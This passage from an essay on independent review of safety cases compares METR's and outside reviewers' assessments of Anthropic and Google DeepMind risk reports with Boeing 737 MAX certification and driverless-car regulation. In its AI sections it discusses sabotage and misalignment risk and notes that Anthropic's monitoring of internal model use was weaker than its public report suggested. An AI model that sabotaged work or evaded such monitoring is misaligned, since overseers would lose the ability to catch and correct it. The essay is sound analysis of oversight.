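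Anthropic doesn't always follow the stricter criteria itself. It named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation contract if it offended Anthropic.

METR is in a better position because it relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. AI companies do give METR free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A company that disliked a review could presumably withdraw this access, so METR has some incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. So far it has been willing to publish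 unwelcome findings anyway.

### What the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found

In its safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm in one particular way. Six outside researchers each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the case, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with the company, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

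The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. Together, they then listed ways the model could cause harm and worked out four in detail. They searched for counterexamples to the company's assumptions and judged how strongly its test results supported its claims. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify using the model. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, a technique Leveson recommends for countering confirmation bias among safety case authors.

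Many of the defects the reviewers found were basic. The company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether this meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the claims covered the model alone or also its tools and safeguards. A safety case for driverless taxis would have comparable gaps if it left out which city the taxis would operate in and whether its claims covered the remote staff.

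One of the company's assumptions was that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found little evidence for this in the paper and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million.

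Knight's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike example counts. Both incidents were also accidents, and Google DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm. That reply would be only partly convincing, because controls that let a mistake through might also miss a deliberate act that looked like a mistake.

The reviewers also found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's own test tasks, but only weak support to the claim the company needed to show, that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. A developer of self-driving taxis has the same problem when it relies on track tests to predict what its cars will do on busy streets.

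Some of the criticisms may be less serious than they sound. The reviewers judged the paper as if the company had used it to decide on a release, although it may have been only a research exercise. Since they saw only published documents, they often couldn't tell whether a missing analysis had been left out of the paper or never done. Some of the defects were departures from a particular format for arguments, and one reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop both the guidance for that format and the review method. The reviewers also praised the company for presenting its argument clearly and for naming some possible defeaters itself.

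The reviewers' main practical lesson was the value of regular contact with the developer. With it, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information, but instead they spent much of their time reconstructing that information. They recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the system and its surroundings, an analysis of the hazards, and an opinion on which parts of the safety case are weakest. Ideally, reviewers should form their own view of the weakest parts before they read the developer's.

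Slow reviews remain a problem, as they are for outside assessors of driverless cars. A single round of criticism took three months, and the reviewers leave open whether a faster review is possible.

### What Anthropic left out of its public report

METR has had much more access to Anthropic than those researchers had to Google DeepMind. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and that review discusses the redactions as well as the argument. A reviewer who sees both versions can judge whether the public one gives a fair impression.

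These reviews also led Anthropic to revise its reports. METR (2026) assessed two versions of the sabotage report in March and expected the company to update the public text to match the newer one. It followed a similar procedure in May, and both times published an appendix explaining how its two reviews differed. The May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research.

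In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of the company's argument. Anthropic had argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers read only the internal version of the August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

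The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than even a careful reader of the public version would have concluded. Monitoring matters to the overall argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which claims that the company could probably mitigate several kinds of catastrophic harm from internal use of its models and has a long appendix on how it monitors that use.

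Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since detailed accounts of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. The company also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments. But the missing parts of a report can point to a less favourable conclusion than the published parts, as they did here.

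Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment section. This review may turn up useful objections, but it can't count as independent because the models being assessed are Claude models, which Anthropic made.

METR had more access for its November review. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

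According to Chan and Huamani, Anthropic redacted a lot this time, so METR couldn't give more detailed estimates of how much AI development had sped up. In October, Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing. A reviewer with more access has more confidential information to write about, so better access can make the report harder for outsiders to check.

### What a favourable review proves

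A favourable verdict is some evidence even if the findings stay private, because a reviewer with a reputation to lose was willing to give it. The strength of that evidence depends on how the developer chose the reviewer and whether an unfavourable verdict would have become public.

Suppose half of all safety cases are sound, and a competent reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 200 safety cases, the reviewer would approve 90 of the 100 sound ones and 30 of the 100 unsound ones. An approved safety case would therefore have a 90 ÷ 120 = 75% chance of being sound, up from 50% before the review.

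If the developer can suppress unfavourable reviews but uses only this one reviewer, an approved safety case still has a 75% chance of being sound, because the reviewer approves the same cases as before. Suppressing reviews does more damage if the developer can try several reviewers and publish the best result. With three equally good reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated, nearly every sound safety case gets at least one approval, but so do 66% of the unsound ones. A safety case with a published approval then has only a 60% chance of being sound.

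A developer can get much the same result by choosing a single lenient reviewer. If the reviewer approves 99% of sound safety cases and 80% of unsound ones, approval raises the chance that a case is sound from 50% to only 55%. Nothing suggests that Waymo or Aurora tried several reviewers or looked for a lenient one. But both chose their own reviewers, and their announcements don't give outsiders enough information to estimate how strict those reviewers were.

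Readers also can't tell from a verdict alone how much the developer had to improve. One reviewer might find nothing wrong, while another finds nine serious problems and approves the safety case after the developer fixes eight. Both could truthfully call the safety case well structured and actively maintained. The second review may have done more for safety, but the public would learn nothing about the remaining problem.

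### Why developers keep findings private

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he said the information was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and because it could have shown others how to develop AI faster, which would have worsened the risks that concerned METR.

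The roadmap argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead over competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions. The two are hard to separate in practice because information a company regards as valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

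Vehicle developers can make the commercial argument too, because a full safety case would show competitors how they design and test their systems. The safety argument is much weaker for them, because the roads would probably become safer if a competitor copied Aurora's best test for emergency braking.

Google DeepMind's reviewers propose a compromise for evidence that has to stay confidential. The developer should disclose that the evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. Anthropic is moving in this direction with three levels of access, which NDTV describes:

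- Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level.
- Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
- The third level combines similar publication rights with access like an employee's. Six METR employees have it, along with office space and company hardware, though they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

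The right to challenge a redaction is valuable because it lets METR warn readers that a missing passage matters without revealing its contents. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic chooses who gets which level of access.

Vehicle developers could publish much more about these reviews without giving away secrets that would help competitors. Aurora and Waymo could state how many claims or procedures their reviewers examined, how many they found inadequate, and how many of those problems are still open. They could also list any information reviewers asked for but didn't receive. Neither company's announcement includes any of this.

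## Can regulators check what developers tell them?

Regulators can demand evidence that developers keep from the public, and can fine a company that withholds it. But they also need staff who understand the evidence and know what to ask for. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner without properly understanding one of its new flight-control functions, even though Boeing could not deliver any of the aircraft without that approval.

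Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a sensor wrongly indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

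The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate much of the work. Since 2009 Boeing has had a unit of its own employees who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of Boeing's designs meet the rules. For the 737 MAX, the process went roughly like this:

1. Boeing wrote certification plans, each explaining how it would show that some part of the aircraft met the rules.
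2. The FAA decided which plans to judge itself and which to leave to Boeing's unit.
3. Boeing's engineers carried out the tests and analyses.
4. For the delegated plans, members of the unit, known as authorised representatives, checked the results and approved them.
5. The FAA judged the plans it had kept, then issued a certificate for the whole design.

The FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 plans (32%) to Boeing, according to a timeline that the US Department of Transportation's inspector general published in 2020. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Delegation normally increases, because a regulator can safely leave more to the company once it knows the design. But Boeing changed MCAS substantially during those years, so part of what the FAA knew was out of date.

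Before 2009, the FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who checked compliance on its behalf, and they dealt with the agency directly. Under the newer system, Boeing chose and managed these engineers, so their independence depended largely on whether their managers interfered with their work.

### How information about MCAS got lost

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in certain steep, fast turns. The original software could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if the aircraft was also pulling unusually high g-forces. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, which meant that one faulty sensor could trigger it.

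The official inquiries found several points at which people who needed to know about MCAS did not learn enough:

- In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an older system, because a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training. An authorised representative went along with this, according to the 2020 report of the House of Representatives' transport committee.
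- In March 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA group that sets training requirements to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, believing that MCAS worked only in rare, high-speed conditions.
- Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change. Key certification engineers and the people responsible for training told the inspector general that they did not.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found that several authorised representatives knew of this, and found no sign that they had told the FAA.

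In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group after learning that MCAS also worked at low speeds.

Some of this was concealment, which a bigger regulator might not have detected either. But the flight-test staff had the information, and it still did not reach the FAA's own engineers. In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's certification work on it independently. The FAA had the authority to refuse approval but no particular reason to do so.

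### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure affected the decisions on MCAS, but Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training requirements low. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX's pilots needed simulator training.

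Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a little over 40 staff, or roughly one for every 35 members. If each FAA employee spent 900 hours a year on oversight, each member would get about 26 hours a year, or half an hour a week. This ratio is crude because not all 1,500 people worked on the MAX, and the FAA had specialists elsewhere.

The case for delegation is still strong. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in 2019 that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA had an interest in defending its own system, but even a much lower figure would be hard to fund. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than most government engineers could, and flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on company staff.

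### What changed after the crashes

Congress kept delegation but reformed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual representatives, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and managers who interfere with representatives risk a fine. In 2024 the FAA also began requiring aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems (SMSs).

An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that gave managers fewer chances to interfere. But managers could still retaliate against representatives through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. A representative could therefore be correctly placed in the organisation and still have a personal reason to approve, like Petra, the imaginary assessor with share options.

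Other recent criticism concerns manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. That October the inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. The incident doesn't show that the 2020 reforms failed, because it involved faulty manufacturing rather than certification of a bad design. But it does suggest that the FAA's difficulty in overseeing Boeing went beyond delegated design work.

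In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. The FAA could learn from this by comparing how many faults each side finds.

### American cars need no approval

American carmakers, by contrast, certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA investigates if it suspects that one doesn't. The standards cover things like brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection, but not how well software drives. A company could therefore truthfully certify a driverless taxi that fails to stop for school buses.

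NHTSA can still order a recall if a vehicle's behaviour amounts to a safety defect, but by then the vehicle is on the road. The government is working on rules for how driverless vehicles behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These rules may take years, because NHTSA is still gathering data for the first performance standards. It announced a three-year, $5 million partnership for this in July 2026, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), so data collection alone could last until 2029.

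NHTSA first asked developers to describe their safety work voluntarily. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB found that only 16 developers had published a safety self-assessment by 2019, while 62 companies held permits to test in California. At least 46 of those permit holders, about three-quarters, had not published one.

In its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), NTSB also criticised NHTSA's guidance for providing no means of evaluating an automated driving system. In its letters of recommendation, NTSB (2019) therefore asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them continually. Evaluation matters more, because making the reports compulsory without evaluating them would only give the public more unchecked reports. NTSB also wanted Arizona to have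 experts examine each application before granting a testing permit.

### The plan for independent assessment

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme, AV STEP, that would have required participating companies to submit an assessment by an independent third party. NHTSA (2025) argued that outside experts could keep up with a fast-changing technology and help the agency manage large amounts of data. Applicants would also have had to use the assessor's findings to propose which safety measures they would report, and to state how many people would respond when a vehicle got into difficulty and how quickly. The programme was voluntary, but it offered participants a route to exemptions from the federal standards.

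The carmakers' trade association, Auto Innovators (2025), sensibly asked who would count as an independent third party, what evidence would be enough, and how the assessments would fit with self-certification. NHTSA could have answered the first two questions by setting criteria like those in UL 4600. The third is harder, because a manufacturer that certifies its own vehicle is legally responsible for that judgement, and an assessor's approval could make it less clear who is responsible.

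NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Its official summary mentions the comments it received and its progress on other work. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency had wanted to oversee a large share of driverless operations, but the industry's response suggested that participation would be "minimal". Companies complained about the reporting burden, and some commenters had concerns about the independent assessors. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, instead wanted the programme to be mandatory.

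Low interest was a good reason to drop a voluntary programme, but it is weak evidence of whether independent assessment works. Companies had less reason to join once other exemptions became easier to get, a change NHTSA cited as progress towards the same goals.

The federal exemption process includes some checking in advance. In July 2026 Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi, covering parts of eight standards. According to Mondaq, the limit is 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA can decide at each step how far Zoox may expand its operations. But Zoox needed the exemption only because its vehicle lacks equipment that the standards require. It would need no federal permission to put the same software into an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, even though the software would be just as likely to make a mistake.

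Congress could require more. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers to have a safety case, though Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) described the path to a comprehensive federal law as uncertain. Transport secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress to make safety management systems compulsory, but he also wants a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. The programme would be bad for safety if it replaced a strict state permit with only a light federal check.

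### How many people are left to check

NHTSA's staff fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the transport department had cut no safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025).

In February 2025 NHTSA lost three of about seven staff who worked on the safety of automated vehicles, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. One of the fired engineers said that very few people in the federal government could adequately understand Tesla's safety case, and that the number was now "almost nonexistent". The engineer may have exaggerated after being fired, and NHTSA has other engineers who study these vehicles. The agency has published no newer figure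 for the team, and its March 2026 report to Congress on automated driving (NHTSA, 2026) lists research projects but not staff numbers.

Suppose four people remained, each with 1,500 working hours a year. If a safety case has 1,000 claims and each takes five hours to review, a complete review takes 5,000 of the team's 6,000 hours, so the team could fully review only one developer's safety case a year. If it examined 100 claims from each safety case instead, it could cover 12 developers. A small team can therefore still do useful checks, provided it chooses the claims itself and has the skill to choose well.

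More staff would not solve everything, because NHTSA was behind on its rules even before the cuts. Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed only six, all of them late.

NHTSA has also remained active with fewer staff. On 8 July 2026 it warned all driverless-vehicle developers about a "clear pattern" of cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. It has also opened several investigations of Waymo. But most of these actions followed events that anyone on the street could see, such as cars blocking ambulances or passing stopped school buses. An agency that mainly reacts to such events will find it harder to spot a developer's false claim that has not yet caused an incident.

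### The Cybercab audit

An audit of Tesla's Cybercab is an example of a check after deployment. The audit dates from 3 September 2026, when Tesla put just over 40 of the two-seat taxis into service in Austin, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026). NHTSA said the audit covered about 1,000 vehicles.

The dispute is about equipment, because one federal standard requires a foot control for the brakes and the Cybercab has no pedals. Tesla maintains that the car complies and needs no exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 vehicles a year, whereas self-certification has no limit. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said he could see no reasonable interpretation of the standards under which the car complied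 (IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*).

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Unlike an audit query, which is only a request, a Special Order is a legal demand (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). NHTSA asked which standards Tesla considered inapplicable to a car without a driver. It also asked whether Tesla had relied on physical tests, simulations or engineering analysis, and whether it had fitted temporary controls for certification and then removed them. Such questions are useful to any assessor because they cover the basis for a claim as well as the claim itself.

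The maximum penalty for failing to answer the 21 requests fully and truthfully is about $139 million. At $27,874 per violation per day, Tesla would reach that maximum after about 5,000 days for a single violation, or 238 days if each request counted separately. The maximum is about a ten-thousandth of Tesla's stock market value, which was roughly $1.4 trillion in September. A recall or a ban on sales would be a much greater threat.

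Tesla replied by 30 October, a month after the original deadline, and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. The only substantial public document was a 30-page guide for emergency workers, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, complains that the public version of Tesla's answers contains no information. NHTSA can still read the full answers, so the secrecy hinders outside scrutiny of the regulator more than the regulator's scrutiny of Tesla. The agency's chief counsel can also require a public version.

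Meanwhile, Tesla started Cybercab rides in Dallas in November and invited selected customers near Austin to buy the car, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. By the middle of that month, Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). Four involved cars without a driver, all at under 5 miles per hour and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human supervisors.

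A check after deployment can work. Zoox also began by certifying its own vehicle, but it withdrew its claim of compliance after NHTSA investigated, and later obtained an exemption. But Philip Koopman told IBTimes Australia that a dispute with Tesla could take years to resolve while the cars stay on the road, and a former NHTSA official pointed out that the agency has not always won such cases in court.

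The audit may also end up enforcing a rule that NHTSA considers outdated. In June 2026 the agency proposed to require brake pedals only in vehicles with manual controls, but would keep the same stopping distances for all vehicles. The old rule applies until the agency finishes that work. If Tesla wins, the public will know that a car can legally lack a brake pedal. The certification audit does not directly test whether the software brakes in time for a child, or whether it drives safely across the range of conditions such a car would need to handle. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said that no public information suggested Tesla was close to driving safely across that range.

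### California's permits

In California, developers need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the vehicles to the public. Companies also need permission from the state's utilities commission to charge for rides. In April 2025 the DMV proposed to make a safety case part of the application for driverless operation.

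The permit also gives the state power after approval. When the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it did not first have to establish a defect under federal law. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has to pass it on to the DMV. This lets the state learn about mistakes that never lead to a crash, which are much more common than crashes and can reveal a false claim sooner.

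### Approval in Europe and under UN rules

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle. EU rules for fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022, require the manufacturer to document its safety argument and its safety management system. A national authority examines both, usually with the help of a testing company called a technical service, and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. The current limit is 1,500 driverless vehicles a year for each model, according to Soha.

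TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo's safety case programme at Waymo's request, also works as a technical service in Europe. In that role it must be independent of the vehicle's design and manufacture, and its findings contribute to a legal decision. However, the manufacturer normally chooses and pays the technical service, much as Gujarat's factories once did with their pollution auditors, and can also choose which country's authority to approach. After Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests, the EU let the European Commission test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car, so a lenient assessor is no longer the only check.

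The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Government agencies will examine applications, and the Act doesn't require a separate outside assessor. It makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give misleading information, and senior managers can be personally liable. This is the most direct answer to what happened with MCAS, because it gives people who know about a problem a strong reason to report it.

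UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers a narrower kind of automation, mainly motorway driving with a person ready to take over. It sets unusually specific competence requirements for assessors, who must be able to audit against ISO 26262 and a related standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction.

A working group completed the draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving in January 2026, and the UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on it in June. Such regulations normally take effect about six months after countries receive formal notice, so this one could not bind anyone much before January 2027. The draft has one version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another for countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States. Both call for a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring on the road, but only the first requires an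 authority to judge the vehicle before it reaches the public.

| Rules | In force in late 2026? | Who examines the safety case and SMS | Independence and payment | Once the cars are on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Yes | Nobody, as a matter of routine | No outside assessor | Investigations, recalls and fines |
| California | Yes | The DMV reviews permit applications | A state agency; the developer pays a fee | The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit |
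| EU | Yes, with a limit on numbers | A national authority, usually with a technical service | The technical service must be independent; the manufacturer pays | The manufacturer reports incidents; authorities can withdraw approval |
| UK | Only in part | Government agencies | No separate assessor; the applicant pays fees | Monitoring, fines and suspension |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, in countries that apply it | A national authority, usually with a technical service | Countries set the details; the manufacturer normally pays | The manufacturer monitors and reports |
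| Broader UN regulation | No | A national authority, or the manufacturer under self-certification | Depends on the country | The manufacturer monitors and reports |

### Should approval come first?

Prior approval takes time, and the delay can lead to more deaths if the new vehicles are safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet would drive a billion miles a year, a distance over which American drivers kill about 12 people. If the fleet would kill only six, delaying it by six months leads to three more deaths. If it would kill 24 and nobody would notice for a year, a review that stops it prevents 12 deaths. A review that always tells the two fleets apart therefore prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, if the chance of a bad fleet is above 20%. At 20%, the expected deaths prevented (0.2 × 12) and the expected deaths from delay (0.8 × 3) are both 2.4.

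Real reviewers make mistakes, which raises that threshold. A regulator with four experts might also take two years to review each safety case, and its approval could give false comfort, as the FAA's did with the 737 MAX. Frequent software releases are as difficult for regulators as for outside assessors.

Regulators rarely have to choose between allowing a billion miles of driving and allowing none. A fleet of 40 taxis drives far less, so delaying it would sacrifice much less benefit and deploying it could do much less harm. That favours letting developers start small, with an independent review before each large expansion, which resembles the conditions on Zoox's exemption. Regulators would then have evidence from real roads for the decisions that matter most. They would still need access to the data and someone who could tell when the developer had left something out.

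### A deadline for AI companies

The US government has asked AI companies for outside checks too. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in early December that the six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

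The deadline does not settle how independent the auditors must be, what they may see, or who will read their findings. It also leaves open how large or skilled the safety teams should be, and whether the auditors or the safety teams can stop a release. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors should check against, are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to choose their auditors.
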